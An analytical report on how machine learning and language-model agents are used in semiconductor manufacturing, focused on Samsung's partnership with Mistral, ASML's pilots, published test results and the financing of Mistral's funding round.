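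Virtual metrology uses a model to predict a wafer's film thickness or etch depth from the processing machine's sensor readings. Physical measurement is slow and expensive, so fabs typically measure only a sample of wafers and use predictions for the rest. *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (2026) lists approaches researchers have tried. One study used a simple neural network to predict film thickness. Another combined a physics model with XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, to estimate how fast a polishing machine removes material.

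The main difficulty is that machines change as they age and after each repair, so an accurate model may become wrong within months. The fab has few new measurements for correcting it, a problem that *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses with small updates. Many companies train a separate model for each machine or product, but *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) notes that these models often work poorly on others. The off-the-shelf study tries TabPFN-3.5, a general model for tables of numbers. It takes the measured wafers as examples along with its input, so its weights don't have to change. General-purpose AI is therefore reaching this field too, though TabPFN-3.5 is not a language model.

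Run-to-run control changes a machine's settings between wafers or batches. Suppose a film should be 100 nanometres thick but comes out at 102, and the machine deposits 2 nanometres a second. Cutting the time by a full second would correct the whole error, but part of it may be random, so a controller might cut only 0.3 seconds, which corrects 30%. If none of the error is random and its cause stays constant, correcting 30% of the remaining error each time leaves 1.4 nanometres on the next wafer and about 0.3 after five corrections. Each correction takes one line of arithmetic. Machine learning mostly supplies better predictions for such controllers, according to *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025), although in some systems it also chooses the settings.

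Maintenance planners weigh the machine time lost by replacing a part too early against the risk of a breakdown if they wait too long. If a planned replacement takes 4 hours and a breakdown stops the machine for 20, replacing the part now is worthwhile once the chance of failure before the next planned stop exceeds 20%. The threshold is lower if a breakdown also ruins wafers. A model estimates the chance of failure from trends such as rising vibration or rising pump current.

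Researchers also use reinforcement learning to decide which batch a machine should process next. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) lists studies of this going back to 2018, most of them aimed at raising a fab's output or shortening the time each wafer spends in it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 wafer in 1,000 is faulty, and a detector flags 95% of the faulty wafers and 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 wafers, it flags 95 of the 100 faulty ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

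If an engineer spends ten minutes on each alarm, the false ones take up 167 hours. People may also lose trust in the alarms, which *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) calls fatigue. Catching every faulty wafer would hardly help, since the share of correct alarms would still be about 9%. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of the good wafers instead of 1% would raise that share to 49%.

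Many systems therefore check each alarm a second time. If the second check dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 47% of the remaining alarms are real, but the system misses about ten faulty wafers instead of five. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) warns that overly strict filtering can hide real defects. It cites a three-stage system for inspecting semiconductors in which 98.2% of the units that the final stage accepted were good, which means that about 1 in 55 accepted units was defective.

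The calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both use the same sensor readings. The second check would do better if it used new information, such as a note saying that a technician replaced the sensor an hour before the alarm. A language model can use such a note, unlike a specialised detector.

### What a language model can add

*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), a study of industrial equipment in general, lists four uses for language models in monitoring: looking up knowledge and managing reports, diagnosing faults on request, raising or verifying alarms, and writing maintenance reports on familiar faults. According to the study, the first is the most mature because the model doesn't have to analyse signals, while agents that verify alarms need further testing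 to find out how robust they are in the field.

In a hypothetical example of how the parts could work together, an engineer sees a ring of failed chips on a wafer map and asks the system what caused it.

1. The language model sends the map to an image classifier, which labels the pattern an edge ring.
2. It writes a database query and finds that 46 of the 50 wafers with this pattern went through the same etching machine.
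3. It searches the maintenance records and finds that a technician replaced a seal on that machine two days before the first bad wafer.
4. It finds a report from last year on a similar ring, which engineers traced to a badly fitted seal.
5. It proposes the seal as the cause and suggests running one test wafer through this machine and another through its neighbour.

An engineer could do all of this, but might need hours to find the two documents, and might never find the old report if another team wrote it. The language model did not need to analyse the image or any sensor readings itself.

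The seal is still only a possible cause. If the machine handles 90% of all wafers at that step, about 45 of any 50 wafers would have gone through it, so the second step provides no evidence. A careful engineer would check this. A language model might too, especially if told to compare bad wafers with good ones, but a fluent answer doesn't show that it did. The test wafers would settle the question.

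Writing analysis code may be just as useful. An engineer can ask for a script that compares the wafers instead of asking for a conclusion, then read the script and run it again on next week's data. Mistakes in such scripts can be hard to see. According to the phototransistor study, many researchers discard samples with missing values. In a fab, readings might be missing from the times when a machine was failing, so a script that dropped those wafers would run without errors but hide the fault.

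### What the tests found

The test closest to everyday use took place at Infineon, a German chipmaker. Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer built an agent for the company's failure-analysis laboratories, where engineers find out why chips failed (*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, 2025). The agent could search the company's internal wiki and records of past cases, and call an image model that looks for air pockets in one type of chip package.

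The researchers ran more than 2,000 tests with 15 questions. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer. Average scores were mostly between 2 and 3. The best set-up scored 3.6 and used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that Mistral released in 2023. Searching a collection of documents before the agent started work raised the best score from 3.25 to 3.6 and added three minutes to each run.

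These scores compare versions of the agent with one another, not with an engineer or an ordinary search engine, so they can't show whether the agent saves time. The grader was also Mixtral, which may have favoured answers in its own style. The agent did use Infineon's real case records and ran as a working prototype on the company's internal cloud, though in a laboratory setting and not on a production line. All the models in the test date from 2023 or 2024, so current models would probably do much better.

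When Dobrovsky and colleagues put worked examples in the instructions, the models often copied details from the examples, such as case numbers, into their answers. An engineer could easily mistake a copied case number for a real match. Instructions without examples worked better.

In *WaferSAGE*, Xu and Lian (2026) of Huahong Grace, a chipmaker in Shanghai, tested whether a small model could both label and explain wafer maps. They started with Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters that reads images and text, and fine-tuned it on questions and answers about public wafer maps. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from about 4.0 to 6.49. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which runs only in the cloud, scored 7.15, and GLM-4.6V, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, scored 4.75.

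This is encouraging for a company that wants to keep its wafer maps in-house. The adapted model is less than 1% of the size of Large 4, and training mattered more than size. Nearly all the gain came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added only 0.009 points, perhaps because the automatic score used as its reward correlated only weakly (0.29) with GPT-5-mini's grades.

The grades are weaker evidence about the causes of defects than about their shapes. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the descriptions behind the training questions and drafted the marking criteria, which people then checked. This probably raised Gemini's own score and rewarded the small model for sounding like Gemini. Wafer maps don't include the history of the machines, so the root causes marked as correct were only plausible. The paper gives the size of the test as 31 wafer maps in one place and 54 in another. The tests did not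 measure whether anyone on a production line found a fault sooner.

Large multimodal models can be very accurate at plain classification. *OmniVinci* (2025) fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters on WM-811K, a public collection of wafer maps, and reached 98.1% accuracy. Two earlier models of the same general type scored 97.6% and 90.8%. But about 85% of the labelled maps in that collection show no defect pattern, so if the test kept those proportions, a program that labelled every map "no pattern" would score 85%. The comparison also leaves out small specialised models, such as a tiny vision transformer with around 6 million parameters. The OmniVinci model is about 1,500 times as large, so it would have to be clearly better to justify its size.

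Other projects feed machine data to language models. *SemiFA* describes agents that write failure reports from defect images and equipment data, although the equipment data in its case studies is artificial. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) adapts a language model to read sensor signals and predict how etching varies across a wafer. Such a model might learn something from its general training that a small network would miss, but its predictions have to be enough better to justify the extra computing.

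A single demonstration is weak evidence of how often an agent goes wrong. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) criticises manufacturing research for relying on such demonstrations and proposes a better test, based on a process that joins parts. The agent uses a fixed monitoring model through a set of software tools and has to judge the quality of a batch or the wear on a production tool. A program calculates the right answer from the same model, so any error comes from the agent rather than the monitoring model. The software records every tool call so the researchers can trace each failure. Samsung could build a similar test from its own records, with questions such as which wafers in a batch exceeded a pressure limit.

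### Samsung's AI factory

Samsung had a large AI programme for its fabs before it signed with Mistral. In October 2025 it announced an AI factory with NVIDIA, a 50,000-processor system that it said it would build up "over the next several years" to connect design, process, equipment and quality control (Samsung, 2025). It also plans to extend the system to fabs abroad, including the one in Taylor, Texas.

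The announcement included one result, a 20-fold gain in computational lithography. A lithography machine can't print the smallest shapes exactly as designers draw them, because light blurs the corners and merges lines that are close together. Software compensates by distorting the shapes on the mask, the template for the pattern, so that the printed result is close to the design. Calculating these distortions takes an enormous amount of computing for each mask. Samsung ran the calculation on NVIDIA's processors with a software library called cuLitho.

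At that speed, a five-day calculation would take six hours. Engineers could correct a mask and try again the same day, which would shorten development but not make the lithography machines print any faster. Neither company said what hardware or test the figure was based on. Samsung gave the figure only for lithography, while NVIDIA also applied it to simulations of transistors and their manufacture.

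The second part of the programme is the digital twin, a virtual copy of a fab that receives data from the real one. Engineers can use it to test a new layout or look for bottlenecks before moving any machines. At NVIDIA's conference in March 2026, Samsung (2026) showed a twin of its Pyeongtaek fab. The twin was connected to the manufacturing execution system, the software that tracks every batch of wafers and sends it to the next machine.

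At the same event, Samsung also described AI agents for three jobs. One set detects equipment alarms and helps to resolve them, another finds defects and corrects the process, and a third analyses drops in yield and recommends what to check next. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026), a central program called the orchestrator connects them. When the monitoring finds something abnormal, it alerts the orchestrator, which calls a diagnostic agent and pulls data from Samsung's older systems. The AI starts to act as soon as the diagnosis is complete.

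Samsung said that this cut the time needed to restore production by about two-thirds. For example, a machine that had lost 3% of its time to such stoppages would now lose 1%, and its output would rise by about 2%. That would be valuable on memory lines that already run around the clock. But Samsung did not say how many machines the figure covers or whether it came from regular production or a trial.

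Samsung uses "agentic AI" as a broad label. It applied the term to a design project that halved the time needed for certain analogue circuits, but the methods it named, reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms (which keep and recombine the best of many trial designs), don't require a language model. In a separate announcement that month, Samsung (2026) said it planned to turn all its factories, including those for phones and appliances, into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030.

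The most recent results are in simulation. At an event in Seoul on 9 November, a Samsung researcher said the company's predictions of how heat warps a chip now ran 1,000 to 4,000 times faster than before (박, 2026, *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속"*). A calculation that had taken about a day finished in a minute or less. The method divides the chip into small regions, predicts the temperature and deformation of each one, and combines the results.

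AI accounts for only part of this speedup. EconoTimes' *Samsung speeds up chip simulation in collaboration with NVIDIA* (2026) describes a case in which the time for a simulation fell from about 18 hours to 41 seconds, a factor of roughly 1,600. The faster version used AI predictions of the material's properties, but it also used a coarser grid and ran on graphics processors instead of an ordinary 32-core processor. The comparison doesn't show how much each of the three changes contributed.

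Samsung has shown progress in computing and simulation since October 2025 but has disclosed much less about its fabs. In its March account, it did not say how many of the 50,000 processors were running, and the only factory result it gave was the shorter recovery time.

### What is left for Mistral's models

The two uses that Samsung named in September, defect detection and equipment optimisation, overlap heavily with the work it described its own agents doing in March. Mistral is therefore joining a programme that already has detectors, a digital twin and software to coordinate them. Mistral's models could replace parts of that programme or add to it.

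One possible role for Mistral is to supply the language model inside the agents. Samsung has not said which model its orchestrator uses, or whether it uses a language model at all. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Showcases AI-Driven Semiconductor Engineering Research and Collaboration with NVIDIA* (2026) describes NVIDIA's plan for simulation tools, in which the agent chooses which designs to try and specialised physics software does the calculations. EconoTimes reported that NVIDIA described this as a future possibility. A Mistral model running on Samsung's own machines could presumably fill that role, and it could work with recipes and yields that Samsung won't send to an outside service.

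Mistral could also help Samsung train new specialised models, such as a small wafer-map model like Xu and Lian's. Mistral has less of an advantage there because Samsung has the data, the process engineers and a newly hired computer vision specialist.

The most promising job for language models is probably helping engineers find the causes of problems, because that work depends on reports and notes that the specialised models don't use. Shortening a serious production problem would be worth far more than saving office time. If 1,000 engineers each saved half an hour a day, Samsung would gain the equivalent of about 60 full-time staff. But if a fault lowered yield by five percentage points in a fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month with 600 chips on each, finding the cause one week earlier would save about 700,000 chips.

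An AI system could start with permission only to read documents and suggest tests, so that a wrong answer would waste some of an engineer's time and perhaps a test wafer. Letting it change a recipe on a running machine is much riskier, since one bad setting could ruin several batches before anyone noticed. Ordinary control software can reduce that risk by rejecting any change outside limits set by engineers, whichever model proposes it. Samsung has not said which actions its current agents can take without a person's approval, or whether a Mistral model would get the same permissions.

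## What have other chip companies got from similar projects?

The closest precedent is the agreement that ASML, the lithography machine maker, signed with Mistral in September 2025. Nine months later, ASML reported that early pilots had identified certain machine faults more than 70% faster than before, with the same accuracy as its engineers. ASML has described aims and early trials for its other work with Mistral, but has not reported measured gains. NVIDIA, Infineon and Huahong Grace have tested language models in more detail, mostly on prepared questions rather than in production.

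### ASML's agreement with Mistral

ASML (2025) announced on 9 September 2025 that it would invest €1.3 billion as lead investor in Mistral's funding round. That gave it about 11% of the company on a fully diluted basis, counting shares that Mistral may still have to issue, for example to employees. Value the Markets' *ASML invests $1.5B in French AI startup Mistral, forming European tech alliance* put the round at €1.7 billion and Mistral's valuation at about €11.7 billion.

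Dutch News' *ASML confirms €1.3 billion investment in French AI firm* (2025) correctly described ASML as Mistral's biggest shareholder. Some trade reports wrongly call it the majority shareholder, but it doesn't own more than half of the company. ASML also received a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, which ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, took. The role is advisory, so ASML can comment on Mistral's strategy and technology but not decide them.

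On the technical side, ASML and Mistral made a looser commitment "to explore the use of AI models" in ASML's products, research and operations. A year later, Samsung used firmer wording, promising that it "will integrate" Mistral's services.

Until then, ASML had developed most of its AI in-house, according to Dutch News. Dassen wrote in the *Financial performance* part of ASML's 2025 annual report that the company needed outside partners to get the benefits of AI. Samsung came to a similar view after building its own assistant, Gauss. Digital Today counts both companies among the chip firms that have been wary of outside AI.

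Dassen chose Mistral mainly for programming. In an October 2025 results interview, ASML (2025) described Mistral's language model as especially good at writing software. Software increasingly determines how fast and precisely ASML's machines work. ASML also sells software separately, and Dassen said in July 2026 that many of the upgrades customers buy for existing machines are largely software, so they raise output without stopping the machine for long.

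ASML had financial reasons too. Futurum Group's *Is an ASML-Mistral Alliance the Blueprint for European AI?* described the deal as a hedge that would support demand for ASML's machines as AI grows. The €1.3 billion investment equals more than a quarter of ASML's research spending in 2025, but ASML received shares it can sell, so the size of the investment is weak evidence that its engineers had found Mistral's models better than the alternatives.

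### The first year's results

Mistral AI's *ASML accelerates advanced semiconductor lithography with Mistral* (2026) listed three initial uses in April. ASML (2026) gave a fuller account in June, after a talk in Paris by Arnaud Hubaux, who runs its AI programme. The table combines both accounts.

| Use | Who would benefit first | Latest public status | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the causes of machine faults from logs | ASML's service engineers | Early pilots | Certain faults identified more than 70% faster |
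| Correcting mask patterns | Chipmakers | Early validation of a first generative AI feature with one customer, January 2026 | No figure given |
| Electron-beam inspection | Chipmakers | Joint work under way | No figure given |
| Agents that check software reliability | ASML's programmers | Initial use case | No figure given |
| Writing technical documentation | ASML's engineers | Initial use case | No figure given |

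The mask work is part of computational lithography, where ASML has used AI for more than a decade. With Mistral, the company wants to improve the recipes that control the correction and produce them sooner. ASML did not name the customer that tried the new feature or say what the customer tested.

This feature may not use a language model. TechInsights' *ASML's Mistral AI investment strategy* argued that ASML's lithography software needs models that combine vision and language, followed by models that generate images. Mistral's Large 4 reads images but outputs only text, so it could help write a correction recipe but not draw the corrected mask.

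Electron-beam inspection has a similar attribution problem. ASML says its AI raises throughput by improving the images and choosing where to inspect, but it does not separate Mistral's contribution from its own. The machine scans a wafer with electrons to photograph very small features. Scanning four times as fast roughly doubles the noise in the image, because fewer electrons reach each point. If AI can remove the extra noise, the machine can inspect four times the area in the same time. Removing noise can also erase a small real defect, so a throughput figure would mean little without the share of defects missed.

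Hubaux's talk included two other achievements, neither of which ASML linked to Mistral. AI helped ASML tune the light source in its most advanced machines, and more light reached the wafer in early tests at a customer. ASML's engineers have also used AI to explore more than 12,000 component designs.

The published results don't cover programming, the main reason for the deal. It should be one of the easier uses to measure, since a company can time changes and count the faults testers find in them. ASML's finance team tracks efficiency across the company as output per person, but Dassen reported no gain from AI on that measure. A rise in 2026 would be hard to interpret, because sales per employee would rise sharply even without AI. ASML expects sales of €43 billion to €45 billion this year, up from €32.7 billion, mainly because chipmakers want more machines. It also planned changes that could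 remove a net 1,700 jobs, about 4% of its workforce, according to its *Strategic report*.

Elsewhere in the annual report, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, wrote that the partnership "lays foundations" for better products and processes. Nobody mentions Mistral in ASML's January, April or July 2026 results interviews. These are short, prepared conversations about orders and production capacity, so the work may still have helped ASML's engineers, but the omission suggests that it was not yet important to sales.

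### What "70% faster" might be worth

A lithography machine contains many sub-systems, including a light source, a stage that moves the wafer, and pumps that cool both. A fault in one often triggers an error in another. For example, a cooling pump might begin to fail and, 40 minutes later, cause the stage to move out of position and stop. An engineer then has to find the pump's first warning among thousands of later messages. A language model can help by comparing the messages with old service records, where another engineer may have described the same sequence in different words.

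ASML did not publish the number of faults in its pilots, the usual diagnosis time or how it measured accuracy. The 70% figure could mean that diagnosis takes 70% less time, which would cut a ten-hour diagnosis to three hours, or that it runs at 1.7 times the speed, which would cut it to about 5.9 hours.

The time saved is worth money when the machine is stopped. ASML's NXE:3800E can process 220 wafers an hour, so saving seven hours would allow about 1,540 more wafer passes, and saving 4.1 hours about 900. A finished wafer needs several passes, one for each layer the machine prints. IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage* quotes Fouquet as saying that demand for chips clearly exceeds supply, so a fab could probably sell the extra output.

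Diagnosis is only part of a repair, though. If replacing the part and recalibrating the machine takes another 20 hours, the total repair time falls from 30 hours to 23 or 25.9, a saving of 23% or 14%. The pilots also covered only "certain" errors. If those errors account for a fifth of ASML's total diagnosis time, diagnosing them in 70% less time would cut that total by 14%.

The accuracy claim depends heavily on the size of the test. If engineers correctly diagnose 80% of faults and the AI system gets 16 out of 20 right, it appears to match them, but with so few cases its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. At the lower end, engineers could lose the time saved on easy faults by replacing parts that were working.

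The language model cannot have analysed all the data by itself, either. ASML's machines generate terabytes of data, and a terabyte of plain text holds roughly 250 billion tokens, about 250,000 times as many as Large 4 accepts at once. Other software must first select the relevant hour or sub-system, or the unusual readings. A better search tool might have saved some of the time without any language model. To find out, ASML would have to compare engineers using the same search tool with and without the model, and it has not reported such a comparison.

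### How the claims compare

The table sets ASML's result beside three tests described earlier and Samsung's own experience with Claude Code.

| Company | What improved | Who measured it, and against what | Can the language model take the credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Time to identify certain machine faults | ASML, apparently against its engineers | Partly, since other software must select the data |
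| NVIDIA | Answers to engineers' questions, by 1.81 points on a seven-point scale | NVIDIA, against a general model of the same size, both with retrieval | Yes, the extra training explains most of the gain |
| Infineon | Answers about failed chips, from 3.25 to 3.6 out of 5 | The agent's developers, against another version of it | No, the gain came from searching documents first |
| Huahong Grace | Descriptions of wafer maps, from about 4.0 to 6.49 out of 10 | The model's developers, against the same model before fine-tuning | Yes, though another language model gave the marks |
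| Samsung | Time for one chip-verification task, from an expected month or more to two days | Samsung, against its own forecast | Partly, since engineers worked with the tool and the forecast may have been too high |

The better-controlled tests were less like factory work. NVIDIA and Huahong Grace each compared two models on the same questions, so they could isolate the effect of training, but they could not show that correct answers saved engineers time. ASML and Samsung reported savings on real work, which is what buyers care about, but published too little to separate the model's effect from that of other changes. Samsung's claim that its own factory agents cut recovery time by about two-thirds has the same weakness.

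These figures can't be meaningfully averaged, because a point on an answer scale can't be converted into hours. The percentages for time aren't comparable either, even though Samsung's two days look far more impressive than ASML's 70%. Samsung's figure describes one task that the company chose to talk about, while ASML's covers at least several faults.

None of the five companies measured yield, partly because the projects had other aims and partly because chipmakers keep their yields secret. They can announce that engineers solve a problem in half the time without revealing anything about the process to rivals, so SK hynix, Micron, TSMC and Intel are more likely to publicize time savings than yield improvements.

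Every company in the table also measured its own project, and companies are more likely to publicise a pilot that worked than one they abandoned. ASML has a further reason to want good results because it owns part of Mistral, and Samsung now has the same reason. The 70% figure may still be accurate, but an outside test would be stronger evidence.

### How much carries over to Samsung's fabs

Fault diagnosis is the part of ASML's experience most relevant to Samsung. Samsung also has years of machine logs and repair notes, and it named equipment optimisation as one of its two uses for Mistral's technology. A similar time saving on even a few common faults would give its memory lines more running time.

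But ASML is diagnosing machines it designed. Its engineers know what each internal error code means, wrote much of the software that produces the codes, and can compare many nearly identical machines at different customers. Samsung runs equipment from many makers, each with its own codes and manuals, and may not have the design documents that explain an unusual reading. Samsung's data-sharing platform for suppliers could help if equipment makers are willing to put what they know about their machines into a model that Samsung controls.

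Samsung has an advantage over ASML because it can see what happens to the wafers. A machine can damage chips without reporting any error, and its maker might learn of the problem only when a customer complains. Samsung can connect a small change in pressure to chips that failed an electrical test six weeks later. Finding that connection is a much harder search, since any of several hundred steps could be responsible, and ASML's pilots provide little evidence about this kind of search.

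Feedback is also slower in yield work. When ASML's engineers replace a suspected part, they usually find out within hours whether the machine works again, and that result can immediately go into the records the model searches. A yield engineer may have to wait weeks for the next wafers to reach the final test. By then the fab may have changed several other things, so nobody can be sure which change helped.

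Almost any company that writes software, including Samsung, shares ASML's interest in using AI for programming. However, Samsung's engineers already have Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ASML's published results contain no programming figures, so they don't show whether Mistral's model would be better.

Samsung could benefit from the lithography projects even without an agreement of its own. It buys ASML's machines, so if Mistral helps ASML produce better mask corrections or faster inspection, Samsung and its competitors can buy the improvement as a product. Such a gain would not show that a model trained on Samsung's data had worked.

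ASML may also be running its models differently from Samsung. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reported in August that ASML was among five companies that had bought several years of computing capacity from Mistral in advance. If ASML uses that capacity for its engineering work, Mistral will operate the hardware and can install new models as they are released. Samsung would have to arrange both within its own infrastructure.

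ASML took about four months to reach an early validation with a customer and nine to report a first figure, which came from pilots. At the same pace, Samsung would reach those points in January and June 2027. It could move faster because it already has factory agents and software to coordinate them. It could also take longer, because Mistral's engineers may need clearance to see process data, and a model that affects production needs more testing than one that suggests which part to replace.

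## Why did Samsung also buy a stake in Mistral?

Samsung says it bought shares in Mistral to support long-term cooperation on technology. It may also want Mistral as a chip customer, but neither company has announced a supply contract. Samsung has not disclosed the size of its stake. If it invested no more than €1 billion, the maximum reported in July, it bought at most about 4.8% of Mistral. A stake that size would give it little control, and the cost would be trivial for a company of Samsung's size.

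### The €3 billion round

Start-ups raise money in rounds by selling new shares to a group of investors. The lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms, which the others accept. Samsung Electronics led this round with two co-leads, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral. One co-lead, PSG Equity, is an American firm that already owned shares in Mistral. The other, the Scaleup Europe Fund, has about €5 billion and is managed by the Swedish investment company EQT. The European Commission created the fund so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*.

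Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* lists 20 more investors. The new ones were the private-equity firm Advent, funds run by the asset manager BlackRock, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. The other 17, including ASML and NVIDIA, already held shares.

In the table, the amounts raised come from Orrick, and the last column divides each amount by the valuation after the round.

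| Round | Raised | Valuation afterwards | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | not given | |
| December 2023 | €385 million | €2 billion | about 19% |
| June 2024 | €600 million | €5.8 billion | about 10% |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | about 15% |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | more than €21 billion | about 14% |

The latest round raised more than the four earlier ones together, which came to €2.79 billion.

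Investors valued Mistral at about €18 billion before adding €3 billion of new cash. That was 54% more than the €11.7 billion valuation of a year earlier, so an investor who bought in 2025 had gained roughly that much by September. TNW wrote that the valuation had nearly doubled in a year, but that comparison uses the €21 billion post-money valuation, which includes the new cash.

### How large Samsung's stake could be

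Investors in the round together bought at most 3 ÷ 21, or about 14.3%, of Mistral. Samsung must have bought less, because 22 others took part. Headlines about a 4.7 trillion won investment are easy to misread because, as 권 pointed out, that is the size of the whole round.

The only published clue to the size of Samsung's investment comes from July. TechNews' *繼微軟後三星也來了！擬砸 10 億歐元投資 Mistral，估值衝破 200 億歐元* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Samsung was discussing an investment of several hundred million euros, possibly as much as about €1 billion. At a valuation of €21 billion, €1 billion would buy about 4.8% of Mistral. Samsung could have changed its offer before September, so 4.8% is a rough guide rather than a firm limit.

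A lower bound is harder to find. If Samsung invested the most of the 23 investors, it put in at least €130 million, enough for a stake of about 0.6%. But a lead investor doesn't always contribute the most.

These estimates assume that all the investors bought new shares at the same price. Samsung would own more if it also bought existing shares from an earlier investor.

ASML probably still owns more of Mistral than Samsung does. It had about 11% after the 2025 round, and the new shares reduced that to about 9.4%, not counting any of them that ASML bought. Samsung would have had to invest about €2 billion to match that stake.

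박's November report on Samsung's third-quarter filing gives no figure for Mistral. The investment would be easy to overlook in Samsung's accounts. *Samsung Electronics' Q3 dividend jumps 12-fold, investors remain disappointed* (Nam, 2026) puts operating profit for July to September at 107.44 trillion won, or about 1.17 trillion won a day. At that rate, Samsung earns €1 billion in less than a day and a half, and the entire Mistral round in about four days. Samsung's annual report, due by the end of March 2027, should list its holdings in other companies and may give the figure.

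Samsung Electronics had not invested in Mistral before, but MergerLinks (2024) lists the group's venture arm among the investors in the June 2024 round. The group as a whole may therefore own slightly more. Nobody has published how much the venture arm invested. If it kept its shares, they were worth roughly two and a half times as much by September 2026, judging by the valuations before and after each round.

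### What Mistral needs the money for

Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that the money would go towards running Mistral's models and developing more advanced ones. In *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*, Mealha reports that the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, emphasised data centres. Mistral is already spending €4 billion on them. One near Paris is running, and Mistral is building another in Sweden. It wants the computing capacity for its own work and to rent to others.

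In the long term, Mensch plans for Mistral to rely entirely on computing capacity it builds itself. Mealha quotes him as saying that the capacity it owns will "grow around 100%" in the next five years. Taken literally, this would only double Mistral's capacity, which seems slow for a company already selling computing power from data centres it has yet to build. Mensch may have meant that Mistral would eventually own about 100% of the capacity it uses.

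Mistral can't pay the €4 billion from sales. Bergqvist expects annual recurring revenue to reach $1 billion, or about €860 million, by the end of 2026. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying the latest month's revenue from continuing contracts by 12, so a fast-growing company's actual sales for the year are lower. Even at the year-end rate, €4 billion is more than four and a half years of revenue, and Mistral also has to pay for staff, electricity and research.

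Some of the money comes from lenders and customers. TNW reported that Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks for the data centre near Paris. In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, according to Landauro and Howcroft. Microsoft did not join the September round, though it had invested €15 million in Mistral in February 2024.

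### What Samsung could gain from the shares

Technical cooperation is the best-supported motive, since Samsung announced the AI partnership and the investment together. Samsung calls its purchase a "strategic equity stake". A large shareholder can usually expect more attention from management than an ordinary customer, and often more information about the company's finances. That attention could help Samsung if it needs Mistral's engineers, whom more than 125 other companies also want. Samsung also has an interest in keeping Mistral in business, because it may run Mistral's models in its fabs for years.

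But Samsung doesn't need shares to get good support. A contract guaranteeing new model versions and a fixed number of engineers would protect it better than a few per cent of the votes. ASML received a seat on an advisory committee with its investment, and Samsung has announced nothing similar. Investors in private companies often negotiate special rights, such as a veto over a sale of the company, but the public doesn't know whether Samsung has any.

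Mistral could also lose some business because of Samsung's stake. SK hynix or Micron might hesitate to give process data to a supplier that Samsung partly owns, even if Samsung never sees the data.

Korean reporters have paid more attention to chip sales. In September, 박 described Mistral as a technology partner and a possible chip customer. 권 argued that Mistral's new data centres could bring orders for Samsung's memory, foundry and logic businesses. The April talks support this view, since Mistral was looking for a reliable chip supplier, according to The Korea Times.

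At present, though, Mistral needs Samsung's memory more than Samsung needs Mistral's orders. *삼성전자, 분기 107조 벌었다···세계 빅테크 새 역사(종합)* (고, 2026) reported in October that Samsung had already sold all the HBM it could supply. Samsung expects the memory shortage to get worse next year, according to *반도체로만 3분기 106조 번 삼성전자…“내년 공급 부족 더 심해진다”(종합)* (이데일리, 2026). Samsung therefore did not have to buy shares in Mistral to find a buyer for its memory. The relationship would be more useful after the shortage, when customers can choose between suppliers again.

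Mistral also has little say over whose HBM it uses. It runs its models on NVIDIA's processors, which come with HBM already attached, so NVIDIA chooses the supplier. Mistral has more choice over ordinary server memory and storage drives. Samsung's foundry needs new customers more than its memory business does, but Mistral would have to design its own chip before becoming a foundry customer, and neither company mentioned such a plan in September.

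No supply contract between Samsung and Mistral had become public by early December 2026. 박's November report mentions multi-year memory contracts with several global customers but doesn't name them. Mistral could be one, but nothing in the report indicates that. Samsung's five largest customers include Alphabet, Amazon and Apple, which buy on a far larger scale than Mistral.

Profit on the shares is unlikely to be Samsung's main reason for buying them. If it invested €1 billion and the shares doubled in value, it would gain about 1.6 trillion won. Nam reported that Samsung's dividend for the third quarter alone was 30 trillion won, more than six times the whole Mistral round. Samsung may also have to wait to sell. Bergqvist said that Mistral might list on a stock exchange one day but was not discussing it.

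Some evidence also suggests a diplomatic motive. Han wrote that the companies timed the signing to coincide with the summit between France and South Korea, and Samsung mentioned the summit in its statement. But the companies had been in concrete talks since April, and news outlets had reported the possible investment seven weeks before the presidents met. The summit probably influenced the date of the signing more than the decision to invest. The two governments may still have helped bring the companies together, since Mensch met Samsung's executives while the French president was visiting Seoul.

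### Samsung's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic

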